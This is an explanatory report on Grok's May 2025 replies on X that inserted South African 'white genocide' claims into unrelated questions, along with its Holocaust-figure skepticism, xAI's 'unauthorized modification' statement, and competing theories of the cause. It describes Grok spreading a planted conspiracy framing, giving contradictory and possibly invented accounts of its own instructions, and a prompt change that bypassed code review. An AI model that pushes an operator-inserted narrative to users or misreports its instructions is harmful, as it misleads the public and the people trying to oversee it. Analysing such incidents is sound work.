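# Grok's "white genocide" replies to unrelated questions, May 2025

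## What did Grok say, and what is the "white genocide" claim?

For several hours on Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, television or a photograph of a puppy. It posted these replies publicly on X, Musk's social network (formerly Twitter). The next evening, xAI attributed them to an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt.

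xAI dates from 2023 and released Grok in November of that year; in 2026 the company became part of SpaceX, and its name is now SpaceX Super Intelligence. Grok is a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text how to produce more of it, and people can use it privately in an app or on a website. The trouble in May 2025 concerned a different route, the @grok account on X. A user posts a question and tags the account, and Grok answers with a post of its own, as The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Short-Circuits With 'White Genocide' Rants* explains. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of 169,137 such exchanges, dates Grok's integration into X to 7 March 2025, so the arrangement was not yet ten weeks old.

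Anyone reading a thread on X can see, copy or dispute an answer from @grok, whereas a chatbot's mistake in a private window usually reaches one person. Many users tag Grok under somebody else's post to find out whether the post is true or, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* puts it, to have it referee an argument. Users have continued to do this. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about and counted 30,390 answers, half of them posted within 59 seconds. Only 968 of those posts displayed a Community Note, a correction that X's users write and vote on.

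Grok's answers depend on its training and on its system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the operator that the model receives before the user's message. Users do not normally see it. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of Sydney, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2023, whose system prompt told it to keep its answers short and to decline jokes that could hurt a group of people. The full article is in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures. An operator can rewrite a system prompt quickly, without retraining the model, and the change then affects every answer the bot gives.

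### The replies

A baseball podcast's account asked Grok for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson. Grok gave a figure for his wins above replacement, an estimate of a player's overall value, and then discussed farm murders in South Africa and the song "Kill the Boer". According to 404 Media, Grok described claims of white genocide as "debated" and added that there was "no conclusive evidence of genocide per mainstream analyses".

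Another user asked Grok to explain a post by Pope Leo XIV in "Fortnite terms", a reference to the video game. Nolan and Smith (2025) print the whole reply in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*. Grok did what the user asked, with advice to drop your weapons and build a base with your squad, and then turned to South Africa, saying that courts there dismiss the genocide claim "as a myth" but "the truth is murky". In a similar answer about business software, quoted in a Bloomberg report on TechCentral, Grok compared switching products to trading a Lego castle for wooden blocks, and a few sentences later said it was "unsure about the South Africa claims". CNN, in a report on Madison365, found that when a user asked for a description of somebody "in the style of pirate", Grok switched to the genocide claim but kept writing like a pirate.

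Grok turned to South Africa sooner when a post gave it less to answer. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and received a reply that began with the claim of white genocide, as the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2025). Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About 'White Genocide'* describes the same test on a comedy writer's picture of a puppy, which the reply never mentioned. Gizmodo also tried a recent Time magazine article and a well-known joke about spending $3,600 on candles, and Grok answered normally both times. Grok therefore did not bring up South Africa in every reply, although some of the coverage gives that impression.

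In most of these replies, Grok treated the claim as disputed, and in several it reported that courts reject it. It leaned the other way in a reply to a user who had posted a landscape and asked where it was. Grok could not pinpoint the place, but wrote that "distrust in mainstream denials of targeted violence is warranted" and mentioned Musk as a voice highlighting the concerns, according to Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025). Quartz describes what seems to be the same exchange and says the picture showed a walking path. In a few replies, Grok also wrote that it had instructions to accept white genocide "as real", though a chatbot's description of its instructions is weak evidence of what they were. One of these replies, about Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appears in Thompson's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (2025).

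Headlines often blurred the difference between raising a claim and endorsing it. Axios wrote in its headline that Grok made "white genocide" claims, and the OECD titled its incident page *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial* (2025). Neither wording fits the replies about Henderson or the pope. The critics still had a point, because calling a claim "highly debated" when courts and crime data do not support it also misleads people, though more subtly. Grok also gave a plainer answer on the same day as those replies. In March, a user had asked it to check a post by Musk on the subject, and it had found no trustworthy source for what he wrote. When the user asked on 14 May whether anything had changed, Grok replied that "no credible evidence" supported the claim, according to Gizmodo.

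Nobody seems to have made a full count, and xAI gave no total. NBC News looked through several days of Grok's posts and found more than 20 that raised white genocide in response to unrelated questions, according to The Daily Beast. That figure is a minimum, because many replies were gone before reporters could look. *Asking Grok* uses a large sample that runs to 28 May 2025 and includes the day of the incident, but it leaves out exchanges in which one of the posts could no longer be retrieved.

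### From the change to the explanation

xAI put the change to Grok's prompt at "approximately 3:15 AM PST" on 14 May. California was on daylight time by then, so the abbreviation is strictly wrong, and the Associated Press simply wrote 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Read that way, it was 6:15 a.m. in New York and 12:15 p.m. in Johannesburg. If xAI really meant standard time, each of those moves an hour later.

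Sources disagree about when the odd replies began. PinkNews' *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot loses it* (2025) reports that Aric Toler, an investigative journalist at the New York Times, drew attention to the problem on Wednesday with a thread of examples and later wrote that X had "fixed it". 404 Media and Platformer both report that the episode lasted a few hours that Wednesday. But The Daily Beast says the replies started a day after the first South African refugees arrived in the United States, which would mean Tuesday 13 May, before the change that xAI described. In Fortune, Nolan and Smith wrote of a pattern "over the last few days", and Axios mentioned screenshots from "the past few days" that it could not immediately verify.

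If Grok gave replies of this kind on Tuesday, xAI's account of the timing is wrong or incomplete. The evidence that it did is thin, though. None of these reports gives a time before Wednesday morning for any particular reply, and "the last few days" may just be loose wording in a story that ran on Thursday. It is better supported that people noticed the replies for several hours on Wednesday. The altered prompt may have been in use for a different length of time, since xAI gave a start time but no end time.

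Deletions began the same day. Gizmodo noted at 6:45 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday that the reply to its puppy test had disappeared along with many others, and Quartz reported that nearly all of them were gone by Thursday morning. Quartz reported that xAI removed the replies, Gizmodo that X did, and AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) that Grok deleted its own posts. xAI owned X by then, so the first two accounts may not conflict. Grok's answers had also changed by Thursday, when it told Fortune that the "white genocide" claim was "widely debunked".

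xAI made its first public comment on Thursday evening, 15 May, in the United States, as CNBC Africa reported. In Europe and South Africa it was already Friday the 16th, or close to it, which is why some accounts carry the later date. More than a day and a half had passed since the change.

### The claim, and why it was in the news

"White genocide" is a conspiracy theory, popular among neo-Nazis and white supremacists, that someone is deliberately causing the extinction of white people worldwide. In the South African version, white South Africans, especially farmers, are being exterminated for their race. Believers cite violent attacks on farms, which do happen and are sometimes horrific, and the song "Kill the Boer".

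"Boer" means farmer in Afrikaans and is also a name for Afrikaners, the white minority that dominated politics under apartheid and descends largely from Dutch settlers. The song comes from the struggle against apartheid, and politicians have kept singing it at rallies since. Musk and others call it incitement to kill white people. A South African court ruled in 2010 that the song was hate speech, but the Equality Court ruled in 2022 that it was not, as Quartz notes.

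American refugee policy had put the claim on the front pages that week. President Donald Trump suspended refugee admissions in general when he took office in January 2025, and in February he signed an order to resettle Afrikaners as victims of racial discrimination. The first 59 people landed near Washington on Monday 12 May, two days before Grok's replies. Trump spoke of a "genocide that's taking place", while South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, called the story of white persecution a "completely false narrative". The programme had admitted nearly 13,000 South Africans by August 2026. Its launch explains why the subject was in the news and why users asked Grok about it, but hardly explains why Grok brought it up in an answer about a shortstop.

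### What the court and the police figures say

A South African judge had rejected the claim three months earlier, in a dispute over a will. Grantland Bray, who had become obsessed with the idea of a coming genocide, left most of his estate to the Boerelegioen, a group that offered paramilitary training. His brothers and sisters asked the Western Cape High Court to set the bequest aside. In *Gerntholtz and Others v Pieterse N.O and Others*, Judge Allie (2025) did so on 18 February, finding the bequest contrary to public policy and also vague, because three different bodies used the group's name. The judge wrote that Bray had wanted the money to help ward off "a white genocide, which is clearly imagined and not real", and called it fear-mongering to present farm murders as the start of such a genocide.

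The finding is clear, but it came in a case about an inheritance. The Boerelegioen's attorney withdrew shortly before the hearing and nobody appeared for the group, though the judge considered its written evidence. The judgment contains no crime statistics and no finding on why people attack farms. Grok told Fortune that the court had ruled that farm attacks were part of broader crime trends, but the judgment contains no such ruling.

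On 23 May 2025, nine days after the incident, the police minister, Senzo Mchunu, gave figures for January to March 2025 in *Release of 2024/2025 Fourth Quarter Crime Statistics*. Six people were murdered on commercial farms, down from 12 in the previous quarter. They were two owners, two employees, a manager and one person who lived on a farm, according to SAnews' *More farm murder victims are African, Police Minister*. The farm resident was white and the other five were Black.

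South Africa is a very violent country, and farm murders are a small share of its murders. *SA's murder crisis* (2025), a statement on the South African policy site Polity, reports 25,423 murders nationwide, evidently over a full year. Of these, 358, or 1.4 percent, were on agricultural land of any kind, and 42 of those 358 involved members of the farming community as the police define it. The national count has since fallen, from 6,536 murders in the first three months of 2024 to 5,181 in the same months of 2026, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Debate about SA's falling murder levels masks a deeper crisis*. Nolan and Smith cite police data suggesting that the motive for the vast majority of farm attacks is theft. They also cite a 2018 analysis by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights group, which found white South Africans underrepresented among murder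 victims.

These figures don't measure exactly how much danger white farmers face. The police do not normally classify victims by race, Mchunu's breakdown covers only six deaths in one quarter, and he was openly trying to rebut the claim. A white farmer in a remote district may well run a higher risk than other people with a similar income. But that would point to robbery and isolation rather than extermination. If white farmers were being exterminated, one would expect many more than six farm deaths in three months, and more than one white victim among them.

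## What was changed, and why did it reach unrelated replies?

xAI blamed the replies on a change to the text that @grok receives before it answers. In its statement of 15 May, which VentureBeat reprints in full, the company gave three sentences to what had happened and most of the rest to remedies.

### What xAI said and what it left out

xAI located the "unauthorized modification" in "the Grok response bot's prompt on X". On this account, someone had altered the written instructions for the @grok account and had left the model itself alone. The change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against the company's policies and "core values". xAI added that it had carried out "a thorough investigation", but it published no findings. Further down, among its promises, it admitted that its code review, the rule that a second person must approve a change before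 it goes live, "was circumvented in this incident".

xAI did not quote the altered text, name the person who altered it or explain how that person got past the review. It did not even name the political topic, and the words "South Africa" appear nowhere in the statement. The oddest part of the episode also went unexplained, because an order to answer in a certain way on one subject does not account for that answer turning up under a question about baseball.

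xAI could have given more detail, as it did about a different failure in July 2025. After Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, the company published three lines of the prompt that it held responsible. It found them through "multiple ablations and experiments", according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces on his blog. An ablation here means removing part of the text to see whether the behavior changes.

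xAI never wrote that an employee made the change in May, though the Associated Press, in Newsday, reported that one did and cited the company as its source. xAI came closest when it promised measures so that "xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review", which implies that an employee had done so. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* pointed out that xAI strongly suggested an insider but avoided the wording one would expect for an ordinary employee. Gizmodo's reading is closer to xAI's text, which would also fit an executive or a contractor with access.

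The phrase "rogue employee" came from Grok. Soon after xAI's statement, a user asked the bot whether it had been put in timeout, and it answered that "some rogue employee at xAI tweaked my prompts without permission". The rest of the reply closely follows the statement, from the breach of xAI's values to the new monitoring team, so Grok was probably paraphrasing it and added "rogue employee" itself. NDTV (2025) quotes the reply but attributes the phrase to xAI at the start of its article. The News Minute's *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized* makes the same mistake.

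### How a reply from @grok is put together

The prompt files that xAI posted after the incident show most of the process. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), an article on a Chinese developer site, reproduces four of these files, including the template for the @grok account.

When a user tags @grok under a post, the system first produces a text about that post. The template labels this text "Post analysis" and tells the model to treat its results as "a first-pass internet search". The thread and any search results presumably enter at this step, though none of the four files clearly describes how it works. Software then fills in the template, which opens by telling the model that it is Grok, replying to a query on X, and that it should be "balanced and neutral". The user's question and the analysis follow, then instructions to answer in the language of the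 question, stay within 750 characters and admit uncertainty. The model reads all of this together and writes the reply.

Only the question and the analysis differ from one user to the next. The 750-character limit applies whether somebody asks about baseball or the pope, and a sentence about South Africa in the same list would apply just as widely unless it was restricted to questions about South Africa. Even then, Grok might not follow the restriction. Mark Riedl, who directs Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing, told 404 Media that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially ones that conflict with other instructions. If that was the cause, he said, xAI had released the change without enough testing.

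One of the best-known replies was to a user who asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Nolan and Smith report that Grok first answered the question (twice since 2020), then started a new paragraph with "Regarding 'white genocide' in South Africa". Grok wrote that some people call it real and cite farm attacks and "Kill the Boer", while courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime. It ended with "I remain skeptical of both narratives", giving as its reasons that the truth is complex and sources can be biased.

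The first part shows that the model received the question and could answer it. The word "Regarding" reads as though the user had also asked about South Africa, as one would expect if the topic had arrived in the same block of text as the question. The style also fits the published template, which includes instructions to put different ideas in separate paragraphs, to be balanced and to be "extremely skeptical". If those lines were already in use on 14 May, the HBO reply may reflect both a new instruction to raise the subject and older instructions about how to write. That would help explain why so many replies raised the claim without endorsing it. But xAI published the template only afterwards, and it may differ from the earlier prompt in other ways.

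### Grok's version of the instruction

The best-known version of the missing text comes from Grok. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, shared an exchange in which the bot gave what it called its "verbatim" instructions. Landymore quotes them in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*. Grok was to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and treat farm attacks and the "Kill the Boer" chant as racially motivated. It was to acknowledge that the issue was complex but make sure this view came through in its answers, "even if the query is unrelated".

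Those last words would explain the HBO reply, and the part about complexity would explain phrases such as "the truth is murky". But the match is weak evidence that the instruction was real, because the replies were public, and anyone who had read twenty of them, or a language model, could have written an instruction to fit. Tufekci herself warned that Grok might have hallucinated the text, meaning it made up something plausible.

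A chatbot can't look up its past settings. When a user asks about its instructions, it can copy them if they are in the text it is currently processing; otherwise it produces a plausible-sounding answer. Willison found in July that Grok "will happily repeat its system prompt", and the published prompt for the chat assistant allows this when a user explicitly asks. So Tufekci may have received the real text if the altered prompt was still in use when she asked, but Landymore doesn't give the time of the exchange.

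Grok was also drawing on coverage of the incident. Its answers to CNBC that Wednesday referred to users' posts and news reports about the strange replies, and included the claim that the circumstances suggested "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data", according to CNBC's report on NBC DFW (2025). Anyone reading the same news could have drawn that conclusion. In an explanation quoted by Willison, xAI later described a similar problem in a newer model, Grok 4. It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme.

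Grok's explanations in May did not agree with each other either. It wrote to Fortune that its creators had "explicitly directed" it to accept the narrative as real and that this had caused the HBO reply, although that reply had not accepted the narrative. *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot brought up 'white genocide' in unrelated queries*, a CNN report by Gold, describes a thread in which Grok denied that anyone had given it such an instruction, then attributed its earlier mention of one to "specific user-provided facts". When CNN asked, Grok attributed the replies to its failure to drop a wrong topic "once I introduced it", which does not explain why it introduced the topic.

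The evidence would have been stronger if several people had received the same text, word for word, in separate conversations while the odd replies were still appearing. Ideally, they would each have phrased the request differently and kept Grok from searching the web or X. An invented prompt would tend to vary between sessions. Grok did repeat the gist several times, sometimes without being asked, which is some evidence that the prompt was real. xAI also later confirmed that there had been some kind of direction. But Grok could pick up its own earlier posts from X, and Landymore could not verify all the screenshots.

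The News Minute reports that independent researchers got similar replies by adding a line before users' prompts that told the chatbot always to treat the "white genocide" claims as true and to cite chants like "Kill the Boer". Such a line is therefore enough to produce the behavior, but many others might do the same, so the experiment cannot show what the actual wording was.

### Competing technical explanations

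Before xAI commented, outsiders had to infer the cause from the replies. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that someone was probably just putting "a bunch of text" about white genocide in front of whatever users sent. He argued that a subtler change to the model would have taken much longer and would have affected only relevant questions. Jen Golbeck, whose dog photograph had prompted one of the replies, noticed that Grok kept making nearly identical points, whereas chatbots usually vary their answers. She concluded that somebody had "hard-coded" the response. A line in the main prompt is also consistent with how quickly the episode ended. It fits a little less well with the many normal answers that Gold mentions from the same afternoon, but a model's output is partly random and depends on the rest of the text as well as the instruction.

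Riedl also considered two slower methods. The first was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small set of example answers. This can make the model apply a new pattern far too widely. The second was amplifying a concept inside the model, as Anthropic did in 2024 with a version of its chatbot Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Riedl said that nobody does that by accident. Platformer points out that it is also far more work than editing a prompt, because Anthropic first had to find the parts of the network that represented the bridge.

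Colin Fraser, a data scientist who works on trust and safety at Meta, doubted that anyone had added a crude line to Grok's main prompt. He had seen several replies in which Grok referred to a "Post Analysis". According to Landymore, he guessed that a separate model, which searches the web and X out of users' sight, had received the instruction and was passing the result to Grok. If so, a user who asked for Grok's system prompt would find nothing unusual in it, and Grok would treat South Africa as part of the material about the post.

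Some of the replies fit Fraser's theory. Golbeck asked "is this true?" about a dog, and Grok took "this" to mean the claim of white genocide. The "user-provided facts" in the CNN thread could also be Grok's description of notes that came with the question. The template that xAI published later has a slot headed "Post analysis", so Fraser was right about how the bot works. The template doesn't show whether anyone had tampered with the contents of that slot. His theory also makes it harder to believe that Tufekci's text was a real copy. Fraser thought that Grok had pieced the wording together from the available evidence, and that it described roughly what had happened.

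UnHerd reported a theory that a developer had noticed more and more users asking about white genocide, and had added a rule to present the topic as controversial without dismissing it entirely. According to the theory, something then broke and Grok applied the rule to everything. This fits the replies better than Tufekci's text does, because most of them called the claim disputed and did not accept it as real. It also fits xAI's phrase "a specific response on a political topic". Such a rule could have been in the main prompt or in the analysis step. The theory differs from Tufekci's version on intent. If the words "even if the query is unrelated" in her version are genuine, somebody wanted the subject to come up everywhere, whereas it spread by mistake if UnHerd's theory is correct.

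David Harris, who teaches AI ethics at UC Berkeley, told CNN that Musk or someone on his team might have tried to make Grok express certain political views and done it badly. He said outsiders might instead have "poisoned" its data by feeding the system so many posts and queries that its answers changed. Poisoning of a model's training data would probably build up over time, show first in answers about South Africa and fade slowly, but the reports describe an abrupt episode that affected questions about sport and television.

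xAI blamed a prompt edit that should have gone through its own code review. If that is true, the cause was not fine-tuning, the Golden Gate method or data poisoning by outsiders. Platformer concluded that xAI had "essentially confirmed the leading theory", a change to the system prompt. That is the most natural reading, but "the Grok response bot's prompt" could also cover the instructions for Fraser's hidden model. UnHerd's overactive rule also remains possible.

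### Doubts about the Holocaust

On Thursday 15 May, the day after the South African replies, a user asked Grok how many Jews had died in the Holocaust. Grok cited six million from "mainstream sources", then wrote that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", saying that numbers can be manipulated for political ends. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* reports that Grok also condemned the genocide. Historians have thoroughly documented the toll of about six million. The Independent noted that the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes grossly minimizing the number of victims.

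The next day, Grok blamed a "programming error" of 14 May. It wrote that a rogue employee was responsible for an unauthorized change that had made it question mainstream narratives. In another answer, quoted by Futurism, it defended the Holocaust reply as "nuanced, not skeptical". Both explanations came from the bot, and xAI's statement does not mention the Holocaust. When The Decoder covered the matter on 19 May in *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), the company had not clarified whether the two incidents were connected.

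It is doubtful that the change led Grok to question the Holocaust figures. xAI described a direction about one political topic, and the lines Landymore quotes from Tufekci's exchange concern only South Africa, so neither would obviously have this effect. The South African replies also seem to have stopped by Thursday, which suggests that xAI had already removed the change. The Decoder proposed that the Holocaust doubts were a side effect of an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" in general, which Grok had reportedly received and may have applied to the Holocaust. Its article includes an image of the temporary prompt "according to Grok", credited to Tufekci, so the text she shared may have gone beyond South Africa, but Grok would still be the only source for the wording.

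Grok's regular prompt, which xAI published, contained a very similar instruction. The Associated Press saw it on GitHub that Thursday. The prompt instructed Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". The Holocaust reply also uses the words "skeptical" and "mainstream". Nobody has published a test of whether this instruction caused the reply. If it did, Grok was following its regular instructions, and undoing the unauthorized change would not have prevented the reply. The Decoder found that by 21 May, Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources.

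## Why did many people doubt xAI's explanation?

Many people suspected that Elon Musk, or somebody trying to please him, was behind the change that xAI called unauthorized. They had only circumstantial evidence, with no log, message or witness to confirm it. To begin with, Grok kept bringing up a subject that Musk, its owner, was posting about that same week.

### Musk's posts and Grok's corrections

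Musk grew up in South Africa, left at 17 and has complained for years about the treatment of white people there. In July 2023, he wrote to President Ramaphosa on X: "They are openly pushing for genocide of white people in South Africa." "They" seems to have meant the Economic Freedom Fighters, an opposition party whose leader, Julius Malema, sings "Kill the Boer", though AFP described the post as an accusation against the country's leaders. In February 2024, Musk accused Malema of calling for the genocide of four million white people. On 24 March 2025, he wrote that the "legacy media" never mentioned white genocide in South Africa because it did not fit their narrative.

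On Tuesday 13 May, the day before the change, Musk shared a video of a South African road lined with white crosses. The original poster claimed each cross represented a murdered white farmer, and Musk added "So many crosses". His post had 43 million views by the time Gizmodo wrote about it on Wednesday. In the top question under it, a user asked Grok for a fact check. Grok answered that the crosses honored victims "of all races, not just white farmers as claimed", and that the attacks were part of South Africa's broader crime problem.

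Grok wrongly identified the crosses as a memorial called the Witkruis Monument. The footage shows a roadside protest in KwaZulu-Natal in September 2020, after robbers had murdered a farming couple. But the farmer who put up the crosses has said they were a tribute to farmers of all races, so Grok's answer was right on the main point.

Critics saw a motive for the change. Musk had made a claim to tens of millions of people, his own chatbot had publicly corrected him, and within a day somebody had altered its instructions on that subject. Grok had also corrected him before. It had found no trustworthy source for his March post, and Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Is Acting Up* reports that it also wrote that courts "dismiss it as unfounded". A few days later it named AfriForum, an Afrikaner lobby group, as South Africa's biggest right-wing liars. When a user then asked why it was going against its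 master, Grok answered, "I don't just echo his views," according to Briefly's *Elon Musk's AI, Grok, Dispels Claims of White Genocide*.

Musk was unhappy with Grok's politics more generally. According to Musk Watch's *The Week in Musk*, training on X users' posts had produced a chatbot that often challenged right-wing grievances. Musk had promised to "shift Grok closer" to what he considered politically neutral.

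The sequence is suggestive but not strong evidence. Grok contradicted Musk so often that almost any change to its prompt would have come soon after a correction, and the March correction had no visible consequence for seven weeks. Refugees from South Africa had also landed in the United States that Monday, so anyone at xAI who followed the news had the subject in mind. The replies also only partly matched Musk's views. He presents white genocide as a fact that the media conceal, whereas most of the replies called it disputed.

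Musk's behavior afterward did not reassure doubters. He kept posting about discrimination against white South Africans, and on 16 May he called the country's Black economic empowerment rules "Apartheid version 2". DiResta writes in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that she looked through his posts that week and found remarks on South African politics and his new character in the video game Diablo, but no mention of Grok's replies.

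### The February precedent

xAI had told a similar story three months earlier. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports how the company responded. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed on X that the line was real. An employee had added it, he wrote, thinking it "would help", and had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation. Babuschkin said in another post that this person had come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI took the line out once people pointed to it.

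Babuschkin also wrote that "Elon was not involved at any point", and that the system was working as it should because users could read the prompt. The change came just days after users shared screenshots in which Grok said that both Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called those replies a "really terrible and bad failure". Grok had also told some users that Musk "spreads lies".

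Several reports on the May incident mentioned the February one, including Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Twice in three months, a change that xAI said it had not approved had pushed Grok toward its owner's side. One such accident is believable, but a second makes people wonder whether either was an accident. The February incident also gives xAI's explanation some support, because if Babuschkin's account was accurate, an employee could alter the prompt alone, out of misplaced helpfulness, without Musk knowing. Both accounts came from xAI, which did not name the employee in either case.

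Babuschkin's denial covered only February. Nobody at xAI appears to have said the same about May, and the statement of 15 May does not mention Musk. Grok did issue a denial when Marlow Stern, a writer at Rolling Stone, asked it whether the rogue employee was Musk. It replied, "Juicy theory! But let's be real, I highly doubt it." Grok added that Musk was the boss and would not need to "sneak around like some intern", according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. But Grok could not have determined who had changed its prompt. A denial from xAI would not have settled much either, since people who distrusted its statement would have distrusted the denial too, but it is odd that the company offered one in February and not in May.

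### Unanswered questions

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, as Platformer points out, while replies were disappearing from X. The delay annoyed people all the more because Musk had often criticized rival companies for secrecy about their AI systems, as the Associated Press noted in Newsday. A day and a half is not long for an internal investigation, though. The company may simply have been finding out what had happened, and the wait by itself is poor evidence of a cover-up.

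xAI's failure to answer questions afterward is harder to excuse. Nolan and Smith had asked who had the authority to give Grok such an instruction. CNN asked whether xAI had suspended or fired the employee and whether it would name the person, according to CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions*. Neither outlet had a reply when it published. A company can have ordinary reasons not to name an employee, including privacy and the risk of harassment, but it can still say that it has disciplined somebody, or that the person was not its owner.

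Later opportunities to question xAI and Musk seem to have revealed nothing more. In July, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked whether the 14 May update to Grok had followed a different process from the company's usual one. No answer appears to be public. In spring 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI and faced hours of cross-examination about his concern for AI safety. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 April that Grok's racist posts had not yet come up.

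Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued the company and SpaceX in June 2026, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). The complaint describes his work on Grok's political bias, but the passage quoted in a Ukrainian summary (Сизов, 2026, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*) concerns the "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025 and his work after them, not the May replies. As of early December 2026, no employee, court or reporter appears to have publicly identified who made the May change or described any punishment.

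### What the critics argued

Before xAI had given any explanation, Paul Graham, a technology investor who co-founded the start-up incubator Y Combinator, said the replies looked like a bug from "a recently applied patch". He hoped he was wrong, because he did not want popular chatbots to be "editorialized on the fly" by the people who control them. xAI's statement later confirmed that there had been a recent change, but by calling it unauthorized, the company disputed that the people in control of Grok had made it.

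Sam Altman shared Graham's post and added a parody. He wrote that he was sure xAI would "provide a full and transparent explanation soon", but that the matter could only be understood "in the context of white genocide in South Africa". His post broke off in the middle of a sentence about following instructions. The joke gave no information about what had happened, and Altman had his own reasons to enjoy the moment, since he runs OpenAI and had been feuding with Musk for years.

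DiResta, who writes about online propaganda, compared the episode with one in early 2024, when Google's Gemini image generator produced Black Founding Fathers, Asian Nazi soldiers and a female pope, apparently because Google had overcorrected for stereotyped results. Musk said at the time that the pictures had exposed Google's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". DiResta argued that Grok had now done what Musk accused Google of, imposing its maker's political slant on people who had asked for something else. Google had also responded more openly than xAI. The executive in charge of Gemini paused the feature, explained the error and apologized.

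The comparison is a fair charge of inconsistency, but it is not evidence of who edited Grok's prompt. DiResta wanted companies to show the values in their chatbots by publishing each version of their system prompts and disclosing when they adjust a model by hand in response to the news. She did not ask companies to remove their values from chatbots, which she did not think they could do.

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, focused on how easily Grok's replies had been changed rather than on who had changed them. He argued that a model ends up expressing what its creators tell it to, whatever values it picks up from its training data. This attempt failed because the replies were so absurdly off topic, and he expected later ones to be subtler and more personal. Newton disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, but his argument holds up regardless because it doesn't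 depend on Musk having given an order.

xAI's explanation was not very reassuring even for readers who believed it. *For One Hilarious, Terrifying Day, Elon Musk's Chatbot Lost Its Mind* (Tufekci, 2025) raises the frightening possibility that a single engineer could change what millions of people take to be true.

### Who could have made the change?

Musk is the obvious suspect, either directly or through someone following his orders. He had the motive described above and has a record of intervening in his products. In 2023, after a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl drew 29 million views and Musk's drew only 9 million, Musk flew to San Francisco and demanded changes to Twitter's algorithm. Users soon saw a flood of his posts. Gizmodo retold this story, which Platformer first reported, and guessed that something similar had happened with Grok, but said there was no proof that he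 was involved.

The hour of the change led to jokes about how late Musk stays up, but he was traveling in the Middle East with Trump. It was 1:15 p.m. in Qatar when the change was made, and an account that tracks his plane indicated that he was about to land in Doha. His location doesn't establish whether he was involved, since he could have given an order earlier or by phone.

There are two better arguments against Musk's involvement. The first, which Grok raised in its quip about the intern, has some force because the owner of a company can usually get a prompt changed without evading review. In the Super Bowl case, Musk made his demand openly to his engineers. If he did the same in May, "unauthorized" was misleading, unless xAI's rules also bind its owner. The second argument is that the replies were poor propaganda, though that may only mean, as David Harris suggested in Gold's CNN report,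 that somebody botched the job.

Grok's contradictions of Musk are weaker evidence in his favor than they look. Shortly before the incident, one of its replies had suggested that he was likely the "biggest disinformation spreader on X", and its replies often disagreed with him on immigration and transgender issues. The contradictions have continued since. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) describes a case from November 2026. Musk evidently does not control everything Grok writes, but he may have tried and failed, because a model's politics are hard to steer precisely. One crude intervention is also compatible with hundreds of contradictions, which might even have provoked it.

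xAI's account could be true if an employee changed Grok by guessing what Musk wanted. Babuschkin said this had happened in February, and Gizmodo also thought workers might have seen Grok correct Musk and wanted to make it agree with him more. Nobody would have had to order the change, and xAI could truthfully call it unauthorized. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that later changes to Grok sometimes came directly in response to Musk's complaints. The main difficulty is that the February incident had ended in public embarrassment, which a sensible employee would have remembered. This explanation needs the fewest extra assumptions, but that is a modest advantage when so little is known. It also leaves Musk with some responsibility, since employees who know what he wants may act without being asked.

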